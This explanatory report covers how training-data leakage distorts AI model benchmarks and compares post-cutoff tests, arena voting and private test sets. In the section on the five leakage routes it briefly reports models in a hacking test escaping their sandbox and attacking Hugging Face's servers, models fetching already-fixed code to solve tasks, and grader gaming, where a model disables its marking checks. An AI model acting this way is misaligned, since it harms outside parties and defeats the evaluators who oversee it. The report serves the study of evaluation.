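# Choosing AI model comparisons that resist training-data leakage: recent data, live user votes and private test sets

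## How test answers reach a model, and why that spoils a comparison

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of marking the answers, used to measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Each question or problem in it is a test item, such as a multiple-choice chemistry question or a faulty program the model has to repair. Software usually marks the answers, and the result is a single percentage. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), calls such tests a common measuring instrument and expects good testing practice to help organisations decide what to buy.

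Most of the models being compared are large language models. A developer trains one by adjusting it until it predicts a very large body of text well. That text is its training data. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, lists public information from the internet among its sources, along with private datasets, user data and text generated by other models. According to Anthropic's public summary of the training data for one model, Claude Opus 5, web collection ran from March 2024 to July 2026, and the collecting software may have encountered most forms of public online data. That software could therefore have collected benchmarks posted on the web.

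A model's training cutoff is the date the developer gives for the end of its training data. Developers sometimes publish a second, similar date. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives a "knowledge cutoff" of May 2025, the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The company's help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, lists August 2025 as the end of the same model's training data. A test question from June 2025 is newer than the knowledge cutoff but could still be in the training data, so anyone who wants unseen questions has to go by the training cutoff.

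### Why unequal exposure does the damage

Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of a test by ability, and its training data contained the answers to a share *c* of the items. If the leaked items are a random sample and the model gets all of them right, its score is *a* + *c*(1 − *a*). Now suppose one model can solve 70% of the test by ability and another 75%. If 40% of the answers leaked only to the weaker model, it scores 82% and the stronger one scores 75%, so a buyer who goes by the score picks the wrong product. If the same 40% leaked to both, they score 82% and 85%. Both scores are too high and the gap shrinks from five points to three, but the order is still right.

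Leakage that all models share is therefore the milder problem, though it still makes close rivals harder to tell apart. Models with equal exposure also may not benefit equally. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a machine-translation experiment in which leakage raised scores about two and a half times as much for a model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) as for one with a billion.

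Models can differ widely in their exposure to a test. Qin, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, studied four public base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a test, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some went on to write out other items from the same test that were not in the input. The researchers counted an item as leaked only when the whole question and the reference answer matched. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems from 2021, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the items with their reference solutions, including a misspelling of "example" in one of them, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

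Qin and colleagues then marked every leaked item as wrong and recomputed the averages over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models, while the DeepSeek model lost 1.5 points. This rule is harsh, because a model might well have solved some of the leaked items unaided. It cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to under 4, which isn't a fair measure of its programming ability. The result shows that ERNIE's lead depends on items whose answers it could recite, but not that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

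### Five routes

Contamination, or leakage, occurs when information about a test's answers reaches a model by a route other than the ability being tested. Reading an encyclopaedia does not contaminate a model for a test of general knowledge, because the test is meant to measure stored knowledge. Angulo and colleagues classify the routes by whether the information arrives in training or during the test and, if in training, by what it is about. They identify five routes, which they call direct, derivative, temporal, distributional and acquired.

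On the direct route, the test item itself gets into the training data, as the HumanEval problems did. This can happen without bad intent. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists web collection of a benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials that work through its problems, and question-and-answer sets for later training, as well as deliberate inclusion by people who want a higher score. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that new benchmarks spread quickly through code repositories, forums and derived datasets, so a developer who excludes the original file may still take in its contents. Filters that look for matching strings of words can also miss rephrased items. In a 2023 experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite, a fairly small model reached GPT-4's level on tests after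 training on rephrased items that such filters had missed. Developers can prevent this kind of leak by finding and removing test items from the training data, and test makers can do so by keeping the items out of circulation.

Keeping test questions secret does not prevent leakage when the documents behind them are public. For example, a private test in clinical genetics might draw each question from a published case report. Nobody outside has seen the questions, but the reports are on the web, so a model may have trained on them and can match a patient's features to a gene by recalling the case. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative contamination and regard it as endemic in fields such as medicine and law, where somebody has to document the right answer publicly before a tester can use it. Test writers can prevent it by checking where their material comes from and by writing questions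 whose answers no single source states.

In temporal leakage, a model's training data covers a later event that reveals the answer. For example, a question may give the model the evidence that existed up to a certain year and ask which gene causes a disease. If researchers found the gene before the model's training cutoff, the model can recall the discovery instead of weighing the evidence. This can happen even if the question was written a day ago, and a search for overlapping text won't detect it. Only questions that were still open at the cutoff avoid this kind of leakage.

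Distributional contamination is harder to identify, because the model has seen only the pattern of the items in training. Angulo and colleagues note that models that do well on newly written arithmetic word problems often fail when someone renames the people in them, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. They propose altering the items in ways that leave the tested ability unchanged and publishing both scores, or publishing the procedure that generates the items so that others can make new ones. Qin and colleagues ran a check of this kind on 89 coding tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had slightly changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%, so the order of the two models stayed the same. The drops alone don't show that distributional contamination was the cause, because a model that had memorised the original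 tasks would lose points too, and the altered tasks may simply be harder.

A model can also acquire answers during the test, since many tests now let it use tools that can find them. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's own test records in 2025 and found that models had downloaded newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair, in which the fault was already fixed. If a model has web access, its searches may return the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes searches that return only a benchmark's name from those that return the passage behind a question, or the question together with its answer. In an extreme case in July 2026, models in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke out of the test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, though accounts differ on whether they were trying to get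 the answers.

Testers can close most of the acquired route by cutting network access, clearing leftover solutions from the test environment and reading the record of what the model did. Angulo and colleagues know of no reliable way to prevent a breakout, only of monitoring from outside. They also note that a model may find an answer in one run and not in another. The makers of a benchmark therefore cannot vouch in advance that answers were not found, and whoever publishes the score has to. Hamin and Edelman call it grader gaming when a model switches off the checks in its marking program. This is a separate problem, because no answer has leaked, and the fix is a better marking program.

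From this list Angulo and colleagues conclude that a private test set closes the direct route and none of the others. This is true almost by definition for the middle three, because keeping a test secret doesn't affect case reports, discoveries or familiar patterns that are already public. For the acquired route the claim is a little too strong. A web search cannot return questions that have never been online, but it can still return the source documents, and a model can still find a solution left in the test environment. Official guidance is compatible with a more limited claim. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine states and the European Union, advises only that private questions or answers can reduce the risk of contamination.

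Two other defects can spoil a ranking without any leak. The first is saturation, which means that a test can no longer separate the best models. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that this happened to the general-knowledge test MMLU once leading models consistently scored above 90%. The second is faulty items, whose official answers are wrong or indefensible. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) shows such errors passing unnoticed from one benchmark into the next. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) observes that when the leaders are within a point of each other, faulty items amounting to a few percent of the test can decide their order.

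### What a published score leaves out

Even without leakage, a score depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software around the model during a test, including the prompts, the tools, the limits on time and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the scoring. The same model can do much better with more attempts or better tools, and Angulo and colleagues judge that such tuning often makes more difference than a new generation of model. The International Network adds that different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Scores from different harnesses are therefore a poor basis for comparing models.

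Angulo and colleagues audited how much of this readers are told. Two coders from outside the team examined the first capability score in each of 41 documents: developers' reports on their own models, papers that introduce benchmarks, and reports by third-party testers. Of the 38 documents left after exclusions, 13% fully reported the elicitation budget, meaning an identifiable harness along with details such as the computing budget and the number of attempts. None addressed all five routes.

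The coders often disagreed. Their median agreement across the eight items they coded was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure is low partly because some entries were almost always "absent", which lowers this statistic even when coders agree. But the coders also disagreed about what counts as an identifiable harness, and 92% of the documents gave at least some information about the budget. The 13% is best read as counting only complete reports under a strict rule. The zero is more reliable, because neither coder found a document that dealt fully with the derivative route.

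### Three designs

One response to leakage is a post-cutoff test. Testers create items from problems or events that appeared after the training cutoff of every model they want to compare, and add newer items as later models arrive. LiveBench, which *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* describes as designed with contamination in mind, adds problems every month from recent programming contests, mathematics and reasoning challenges.

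An arena is a public site that collects live votes. A user types any prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. There is no answer key or fixed list of questions. The operator uses a formula, the Bradley–Terry model, to turn these pairwise wins and losses into one rating for each model.

The remaining design is a private test set, whose owner keeps the questions and answers secret, runs the models on the questions and releases only the scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is setting up a programme of this kind, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which developers can volunteer models for testing on unreleased data in a closed environment. Many commercial models run only on their developers' servers, so the owner has to send the questions there to test them, which makes the test set semi-private.

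## The case for tests built from material newer than the model

Supporters of post-cutoff tests argue that a model cannot have trained on questions written after its training cutoff. To check this, a tester needs only the date each question was written and the model's cutoff date. The tester does not have to search the training data, which outsiders can rarely see, or keep the questions hidden. The argument assumes that developers state their cutoffs correctly.

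Testers can publish everything about a test whose questions are newer than the model, because the model can't have seen those questions in training. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe MathArena, a site where they test models on mathematics and publish the questions, the models' answers and the settings of each run. A reader who doubts a score can look up the question, check the official answer and repeat the test.

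Supporters also prefer tasks that software can mark, such as writing code that either passes or fails its tests, or solving an equation with a definite solution. LiveBench uses no human or AI judges, on the grounds that they introduce their own biases and grade hard questions unreliably.

Much of the material for these tests is already being produced for other reasons. Programmers fix bugs every day, contest organisers set new problems every year, and mathematicians keep publishing theorems. *MathArena* (2025), the paper that introduced the site, adds that organisers have already vetted contest problems before testers use them.

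### From a bug report to a test item

SWE-bench, a benchmark from October 2023, gives a model the code of a real software project and an issue, a written report of a fault or missing feature. The model must change the code so that the project's tests pass. The 2,294 tasks come from 12 projects and have not changed since, so any later model may have trained on them. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) aims to provide a continuous supply of new tasks. Most of the team works at Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI.

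Their pipeline starts on GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. A developer who has fixed an issue submits the change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. The team downloaded about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from more than 30,000 projects written mainly in Python and licensed for reuse. They kept a pull request only if it had been merged, resolved a single issue, changed between one and 15 files, and included changes to both tests and other code. About 153,400 candidates remained. The pipeline uses each candidate's changes to ordinary code as the reference fix and its changes to test files for marking.

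Each task then needs an environment where its tests can run, which is a sealed copy of the project with all the libraries it depends on. Earlier benchmark makers built these by hand, which limited them to a few well-known projects. Badertdinov and colleagues have a language model read the project's setup files and write up to three installation recipes. If a recipe fails, the model uses the error messages to correct it. This gave a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the projects. The other projects are presumably harder to install, so the surviving tasks are not a random sample of Python work.

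Next, the software runs the tests before and after applying the reference fix. At least one test must fail before the fix. After it, every test that failed must pass, and every test that passed must still pass. A candidate that meets these conditions has at least one known solution, but it can still be a bad question if the tests require something the issue doesn't mention. People checked for such defects in each of the 500 SWE-bench tasks that make up SWE-bench Verified. Badertdinov and colleagues had 21,336 tasks, too many to check by hand, so they trained a model to imitate those people's judgements.

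On examples held back from training, the model matched the human label 81% of the time for difficulty, 79% for the clarity of the issue and 67% for the fairness of the tests. The 79% is less impressive than it looks because 329 of the 413 examples had the same clarity label, so a program that always gave that label would have scored 80%. The team accepts that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, so scores may be lower than on a hand-checked test.

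The SWE-rebench team also runs every model itself in a single harness. Each model gets the same prompts and works in the same minimal loop of reasoning, issuing a command and seeing the result. The team acknowledges that tuning the harness to a particular model could raise that model's score, but its aim is a common baseline.

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so each model attempts the full set five times. The leaderboard shows the average share of tasks solved, with a standard error, and "pass@5", the share solved in at least one run.

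If a reader selects tasks older than a model, the leaderboard marks that model's score in red as possibly contaminated. The check uses the model's release date rather than its training cutoff. Developers normally release a model some time after its training data ends, so this cautious rule will flag some tasks that the model cannot have trained on.

The project has grown since its first leaderboard, which used 294 tasks. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the pipeline to 20 programming languages and 32,079 tasks, meant for training as well as testing. In June 2026, Andriushchenko (2026) published 860 Python tasks from the leaderboard, sorted by month, in *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*. Around July, the leaderboard expanded beyond Python, with results in five languages, according to Daily News' *SWE-rebench Benchmark Releases Multilingual Update for Software Engineering Tasks*.

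### A second pipeline, with an agent to build the environments

Zhang, He and colleagues at Microsoft built SWE-bench-Live on much the same plan (*SWE-bench Goes Live!*, 2025). Its first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, which the team chose from 2,609 that met its conditions on popularity, activity and licensing.

The two pipelines differ most in how they build the environment. Zhang and colleagues use an agent, a model that acts through tools. Their program, RepoLaunch, first finds the files that explain how to install the project and picks a suitable base system. The agent then types commands, reads the errors and tries again, searching the web if it gets stuck. When the project appears to work, a second agent runs the tests and sends any failures back to the first. Badertdinov and colleagues had also tried an interactive agent, which sometimes did better than their recipes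 but needed far more computing.

A project from early 2024 may fail to install today because the libraries it uses have changed. RepoLaunch therefore limits the installer to library versions that existed when the project's snapshot was taken. The team also runs each task's tests several times and drops any task whose results vary.

Zhang and colleagues report that, with the same harness and settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of the older SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the newer SWE-bench-Live. They suggest that models and harnesses may have become overfitted to the older benchmark. Leakage could be part of the reason, but people had removed defective tasks from SWE-bench Verified and not from SWE-bench-Live, so the gap doesn't show how much leakage contributed.

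In the breakdown by date, the share of tasks solved stayed fairly level from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, which suggests that newer issues are not inherently harder. But a regularly updated benchmark is not automatically a post-cutoff test. Most of the tasks are older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so anyone who wants unseen tasks has to select the recent ones.

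SWE-bench-Live (2025) had reached 1,565 tasks from 164 projects by June 2025, and the team planned monthly updates. Versions for other programming languages and for Windows followed in January and March 2026.

### Contest problems, puzzles and new theorems

LiveBench applies the idea to a wider range of abilities: mathematics, reasoning, data analysis, language, coding and following instructions. Every question has an objectively correct answer, so a program can mark it. According to UKGovernmentBEIS's *LiveBench*, a guide in the British government's collection of AI tests, the questions are all replaced every six months. LiveBench also delays publishing its newest questions, which adds protection against leakage but prevents readers from inspecting them in the meantime.

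LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so a tester can select those published after a given cutoff, if there are any. In its original form, it tests models on writing programs, repairing them after an error, predicting what a given program will do, and working out the correct output for a test case. systems-analysis.ru reports that in July 2026 the latest public release contained 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Anthropic dates the end of Claude Opus 4.6's training data to August 2025, so that release contains no problems published after that model's cutoff.

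MathArena began by testing models on new mathematics contests as soon as the problems came out. The problems were fresh, but they did not stay hard as models improved. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) reports that by September 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had both scored 100% on that year's AIME, an American contest for school students. Dekoninck and colleagues have retired all of MathArena's contest tests because of saturation and worries about contamination.

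They now draw on research papers newly posted to arXiv, a server for preprints. Each question in ArXivMath, one of their tests, has a definite final answer, such as a number or a formula. Every month a language model screens the abstracts of new papers and rejects about 95% of them. It then reads the full text of the others, writes a question where it finds a suitable result, and checks that the question is complete and doesn't give away its answer. A person reviews the remaining questions. The team counts each monthly edition towards the ranking for three months, then retires it. They skipped July 2026 for lack of money.

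Since August 2026 the team has favoured mathematical questions that were open until the new paper answered them. In the August edition, 25 of 57 questions came from such papers. This helps against both temporal and direct leakage. The models can run calculations on a local computer but have no internet access, so they cannot look up the paper.

Two companion tests use the same source. BrokenArXiv prompts models to prove claims that new papers have refuted, and gives full marks only for answering that the claim is false. ArXivLean requires proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so it comes closest to the ideal of marking without a judge.

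ArXivMath has moved some way from that ideal. As the answers grew more complicated, the program that compared them with the official ones needed more and more help from people, and in August 2026 the team replaced it with a language model. The new judge gave the correct mark 99.65% of the time on earlier editions. It only decides whether two expressions are equal, so a bias toward one style of answer can have little effect on the result.

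A larger worry is that OpenAI's models write the questions and an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, tops the ranking. GPT-6.1 Sol itself wrote the questions for the September and October editions of BrokenArXiv. Dekoninck and colleagues reply that, across 28 models, ArXivMath scores have a 0.95 correlation with scores on a set of very hard problems written by human experts. This makes a large bias in ArXivMath unlikely. But because the models differ so much in strength, the correlation could stay that high even if the choice of question writer favoured one of the leaders by a few points.

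### How many tasks can three models share?

A post-cutoff test has to be newer than every model on it, which can leave very few tasks. If a benchmark gains 50 tasks a month, it has 600 after a year. That monthly rate is close to SWE-rebench's in early 2026. AI-Radar (2026) counted 48 new tasks for January, and SWE-rebench (2026) had 57 for February. Suppose three models have training data that ends in March, June and September of that year, and the tasks from the last three months happen to be harder than the earlier ones.

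| Model | Training cutoff | Tasks newer than its own cutoff | Solved among those | Solved among the 150 tasks from October to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 March | 450 | 240 (53%) | 60 (40%) |
| B | 30 June | 300 | 156 (52%) | 63 (42%) |
| C | 30 September | 150 | 69 (46%) | 69 (46%) |

Using all 600 tasks would be unfair, because C may have trained on 450 of them and A on only 150. On any fixed public test, the model with the latest cutoff has had the most opportunity to see the answers, so leakage tends to inflate new models' scores and make progress look faster than it is.

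Scoring each model on all the tasks newer than its own cutoff removes the leakage, but the comparison is still unfair. A ranks first and C last, although C does best on the only tasks that are newer than all three cutoffs. A and B score higher overall because their averages include easier months.

The remedy is the common-window rule, which compares models only on tasks created after the latest training cutoff among them. Here that means October to December, which leaves 150 of the 600 tasks, and the order is C, B, A. A comparison of only A and B could use 300 tasks, so adding C halves the number. If a fourth model had a cutoff of 30 November, only December's 50 tasks would be left. Each task would then count for two percentage points, and chance could easily decide a close contest.

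Using release dates shrinks the window further. If C's developer released it on 1 December, a tester following SWE-rebench's rule would also have only 50 tasks left.

### Why scores from different months don't compare

In a real counterpart to the invented example, SWE-rebench tested these five models on its January 2026 tasks and again on its February tasks. The January figure for Kimi K2.5 and all the February figures come from SWE-rebench, and the other January figures from AI-Radar.

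| Model | January tasks solved | February tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% |

All five scores rose by 13 to 21 points in a month. The tasks were different, and the team had also changed the harness. The team removed a worked demonstration from the prompt, lifted a limit of 80 steps per task and, for some tasks, began telling the models the names of the functions the tests call. The published scores don't show how much of the rise came from each change.

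Qwen3-Coder-Next trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by about 11 points in both January and February, but a buyer who compared Qwen's February score with Claude's January score would put Qwen ahead by almost three. Even same-month comparisons can rank close rivals differently from one month to the next. Kimi K2 Thinking led Kimi K2.5 by six points in January and trailed it by one in February.

When all the scores move together, the cause is probably the tasks or the harness. When only one model's score falls, it is worth checking for leakage, because a model that has trained on older tasks should do worse on new ones. Dekoninck and colleagues compare scores on editions from before and after a model's release and find them almost always very consistent. But in their figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped from 64.2% on the September edition of ArXivMath to 45.7% on the October edition, while the four other models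 they list lost between one and seven points. Leakage of the September questions could explain the larger drop, but it could also be chance, since each edition has only about 50 questions.

The direct way to make scores comparable is to run every model on the same tasks in the same harness. SWE-rebench's leaderboard lets readers choose a range of dates and shows a score only for models that the team has run on the whole range. For February 2026 it showed scores for 34 entries and "N/A" for 63, many of them older models that the team had stopped testing. To bring one of those back into the comparison, someone has to pay to run it five times on the new tasks. The team has since moved to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports 110 new tasks covering March, April and part of May. Larger batches put more tasks in the date range that models share, but they delay results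 for new models.

To reduce the number of repeat runs in MathArena, Dekoninck and colleagues fit a statistical model to all the results they have, estimating how able each AI model is and how hard the tests are. They use an AI model's real scores where they exist and predict its results only on questions it never attempted. This puts old and new models on one scale at much lower cost. However, the estimates also draw on the retired tests. If the answers to one of those tests were in an AI model's training data, its inflated score there would raise its predicted score on the new questions.

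SWE-bench-Live's main set is planned to grow by 50 tasks a month, while two smaller selections stay frozen so that all models are scored on the same tasks. The frozen selections are convenient for comparing models whose training cutoffs all fall before the tasks. If a model with a later cutoff is added to the comparison, its score on them has the same weakness as a score on the original SWE-bench.

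## The case for ranking models by live user votes

Post-cutoff tests need a way to mark answers and a team that keeps finding new tasks. In an arena, users supply the questions and judge the answers. Arena, the best-known site of this kind, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS. It later became a company called LMArena, which has since been renamed Arena.

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes and 427 models in its ranking for text conversations. Some of the 427 entries are the same model at different reasoning settings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the vote total includes comparisons with models that the ranking does not show.

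### Fresh prompts and no answer key

LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) argues that a good benchmark should separate models clearly, reflect what people prefer in real use, and change often enough to avoid overfitting and leakage. It argues that fixed multiple-choice tests such as MMLU meet none of these criteria.

Users write most arena prompts just before the models answer them, so a model is unlikely to have trained on those prompts. Nobody writes an official answer, so there is no answer key to leak. Memorization is also less of a problem here than on a benchmark, because a user who asks for a fact has no reason to mind if the model remembered it.

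Users do repeat one another's prompts, though. Since July 2025, Arena has counted how often each prompt appears and kept only a limited number of votes on the most common ones, which removes about 10% of all votes. The podcast Latent Space summarises an Arena co-founder's vision for the site as "constantly fresh, immune to overfitting". "Constantly fresh" is mostly right, but "immune to overfitting" is too strong, because a developer can fit a model to voters' tastes without seeing any prompt in advance.

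Defenders also argue that votes capture qualities that tests with fixed answers miss. A program can't grade a condolence letter or decide whether an explanation suits a beginner, but the person who asked for it can. Using an AI model as the judge introduces bias. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that set out the method, found that ordinary users' votes agreed well with those of experts.

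However, votes are a poor guide to accuracy. When Arena checked answers for factual errors in July 2026, it found only a weak positive correlation between a model's accuracy and its rating. This is partly because a model can avoid all errors by declining to give an informative answer, which users dislike. Arena responded with a separate ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. That ranking, or a test with an answer key, is more useful to a buyer who needs correct answers above all.

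### One vote, from prompt to rating

A user types a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, as "Model A" and "Model B". The user can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which studies votes from the site's LMSYS period, lists four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the user votes, so a model's reputation can't influence the vote.

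Arena's *FAQ* adds that the ranking excludes votes cast after the names are known and votes from the mode in which users choose the two models themselves. After each vote, the site draws a new pair of models, even if the user stays in the same chat.

Arena then discards votes from conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, for instance by asking its name. These account for less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal.

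The remaining votes go into the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single rating, R. On the 400-point scale familiar from chess, the probability that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 20 points, the exponent is −20/400, or −0.05. Ten to that power is about 0.89, and 1/(1 + 0.89) is about 0.53, so A should win about 53% of votes. A 100-point lead gives about 64%. The expected share depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 50 points to every rating would not change it.

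The formula shows how close the leading models are. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was rated 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon 1,520, so Carbon should win about 51 of every 100 votes between them. It should win about 55 in 100 against Muse Spark 1.2, which was in fifteenth place with 1,493. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model rated 1,305, should still win about 22 votes in 100 against Gemini 4 Carbon.

Arena's software calculates the ratings with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome with two possible values. For each comparison, it records which model was on the left, which was on the right, and which won. It then finds the ratings whose predicted probabilities best fit all the results. A vote between models A and B can therefore also shift the rating of model C, if C has been compared with either of them.

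Chess federations traditionally use the Elo system, which updates the two players' ratings after each game. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) compares this method with fitting all the results at once. Game-by-game updates adapt when the players change, but they never settle on a final value, whereas fitting all the results at once does, provided there is a stable true rating. The second method suits an arena because many of the models on it are fixed versions.

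Outsiders can check how LMArena calculates its ranking. In *Arena-Rank*, the company announced the release of its ranking code, which anyone can run on the votes it has published. But it publishes only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can't reproduce the full current ranking.

### What a single rating assumes

One rating per model can describe the votes only if preferences are consistent in several ways. First, they must be consistent across pairs of models. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A must lead C by 200 and win about 76% of the votes between them. If voters actually preferred C to A, perhaps because C is strong where A is weak, no set of three ratings could represent all three preferences, and the regression would produce a compromise that fits none of the pairs well.

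Preferences also have to be consistent across prompts, or the ranking will depend on what people ask. Suppose A wins 70% of its votes against B on coding prompts but only 40% on writing prompts. If half the prompts are about coding and half about writing, A wins 55% overall, which corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. If only a fifth are about coding, A wins 46% and trails by 28 points, even though neither model has changed.

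The last requirement is consistency over time, because the regression combines old votes with new ones. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that voters' standards have risen. If people simply become stricter with both answers, their choice between the two may not change. A shift in what they value, such as a growing dislike of long answers, is a bigger problem because a retired model keeps votes that reflect the old preferences. Arena describes human preferences as a moving target.

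Ties are also hard to handle because the formula covers only wins and losses. As Arena notes, a tie can mean both answers were good or both were bad, and treating every comparison as a win or loss loses that information.

### Choosing the pairs and measuring the uncertainty

Arena chooses which models users compare. Under its policy, every comparison includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of comparisons include only such models. Public models usually have an equal chance of selection, though Arena makes adjustments for the ranking's integrity and users' experience. In an earlier post marking its second anniversary, LMArena said it showed the best models more often because users wanted them, and new models more often so that their ratings would settle quickly.

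Comparing some models more often than others can distort a ranking. The University of Michigan (2025) described an experiment in which researchers fitted several rating systems to parts of two crowdsourced datasets, one from Chatbot Arena and one they had collected earlier. They then compared the rankings with win rates in the rest of the data. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results. Bradley–Terry could also be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons.

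Also in July 2025, Arena introduced an improved correction for this problem. It gives less weight to each comparison when comparisons of that kind are more common, so that a popular model doesn't dominate the fit. Arena says this makes the ratings unbiased however it sets the selection probabilities. The correction also adds random variation to the ratings, and the published margins of error grew wider.

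Those margins are 95% confidence intervals. Arena used to compute them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the votes, recalculating the ratings from each one and measuring how much the ratings vary. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing.

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家, lists Claude Fable 5 first in early September, with a score of 1,507 ± 5 from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 second, with 1,505 ± 4 from 72,099. The two intervals overlap from 1,502 to 1,509, so the votes don't establish which model is better.

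To show this, Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, giving the model's best and worst possible ranks. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above the model's lower limit. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second in September, but its best possible rank was first because no model's interval lay wholly above its own.

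The intervals cover only chance variation in the votes. They would be just as narrow if the voters shared a bias or if their prompts were very different from a particular buyer's work.

New models take time to collect votes, so since July 2026 Arena has published interim scores called AutoEval. It trained a reward model, an AI model that predicts which answer people will prefer, on millions of past votes. The new model answers prompts that real users have sent, and the reward model's predictions replace human votes. Arena tested the method on models released after April 2026, using a reward model trained only on earlier data. The interim ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. When two models were more than 15 points apart, AutoEval always put them in the same order as the human votes did.

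That is good evidence that AutoEval can roughly rank new models. The evidence is weaker for the leaders, which are often within five points of each other, too close for even human votes to separate. Interim scores also protect less against leakage, because the prompts are no longer new when the model answers them. Arena labels these scores and updates them once enough people have voted.

### Categories of prompt

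Arena also sorts prompts into categories and ranks the models within each, which partly answers the objection that a single rating hides differences between tasks. In November 2025 it added eight occupational categories, such as law and government, medicine and healthcare, and mathematics. Its Expert category contains the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specialised and demanding reasoning, while the older Hard category contains about a third of all prompts.

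The Software and IT Services ranking of 22 November 2026 used 3,086,586 votes, about a third of the total. Gemini 4 Carbon led this ranking by one point and the overall ranking by seven. Its rating was 1,549 for software and 1,527 overall. A rating only describes a model's position relative to others in the same ranking, so the higher number doesn't mean that the model is better at software than at other things.

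A narrower category fits a buyer's needs better but has fewer votes, so its confidence intervals are wider. Arena can also put prompts in the wrong category. In October 2025, it found that its Coding category included prompts that only looked like code, and it removed them from both past and new data.

### Taking out length and formatting

In 2024, some users wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high on Chatbot Arena and the Claude models so low. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers. They developed a correction called style control, which adds the style of the two answers to the regression used to rank the models.

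The ordinary regression predicts each vote from the difference between the two models' ratings. Style control adds the differences between the two answers in length, measured in tokens, and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so a 20-token gap counts as about 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The regression estimates the ratings and each feature's effect on voters at the same time.

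Suppose A leads B by 20 points in the ordinary ranking, and A typically writes 600 tokens where B writes 400. The length difference as a share of their combined length is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If a difference of 1.0 adds 150 points, as estimated from the votes on all models, A's extra length adds 30. After adjusting for length, A trails B by 10 points.

On the real votes, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

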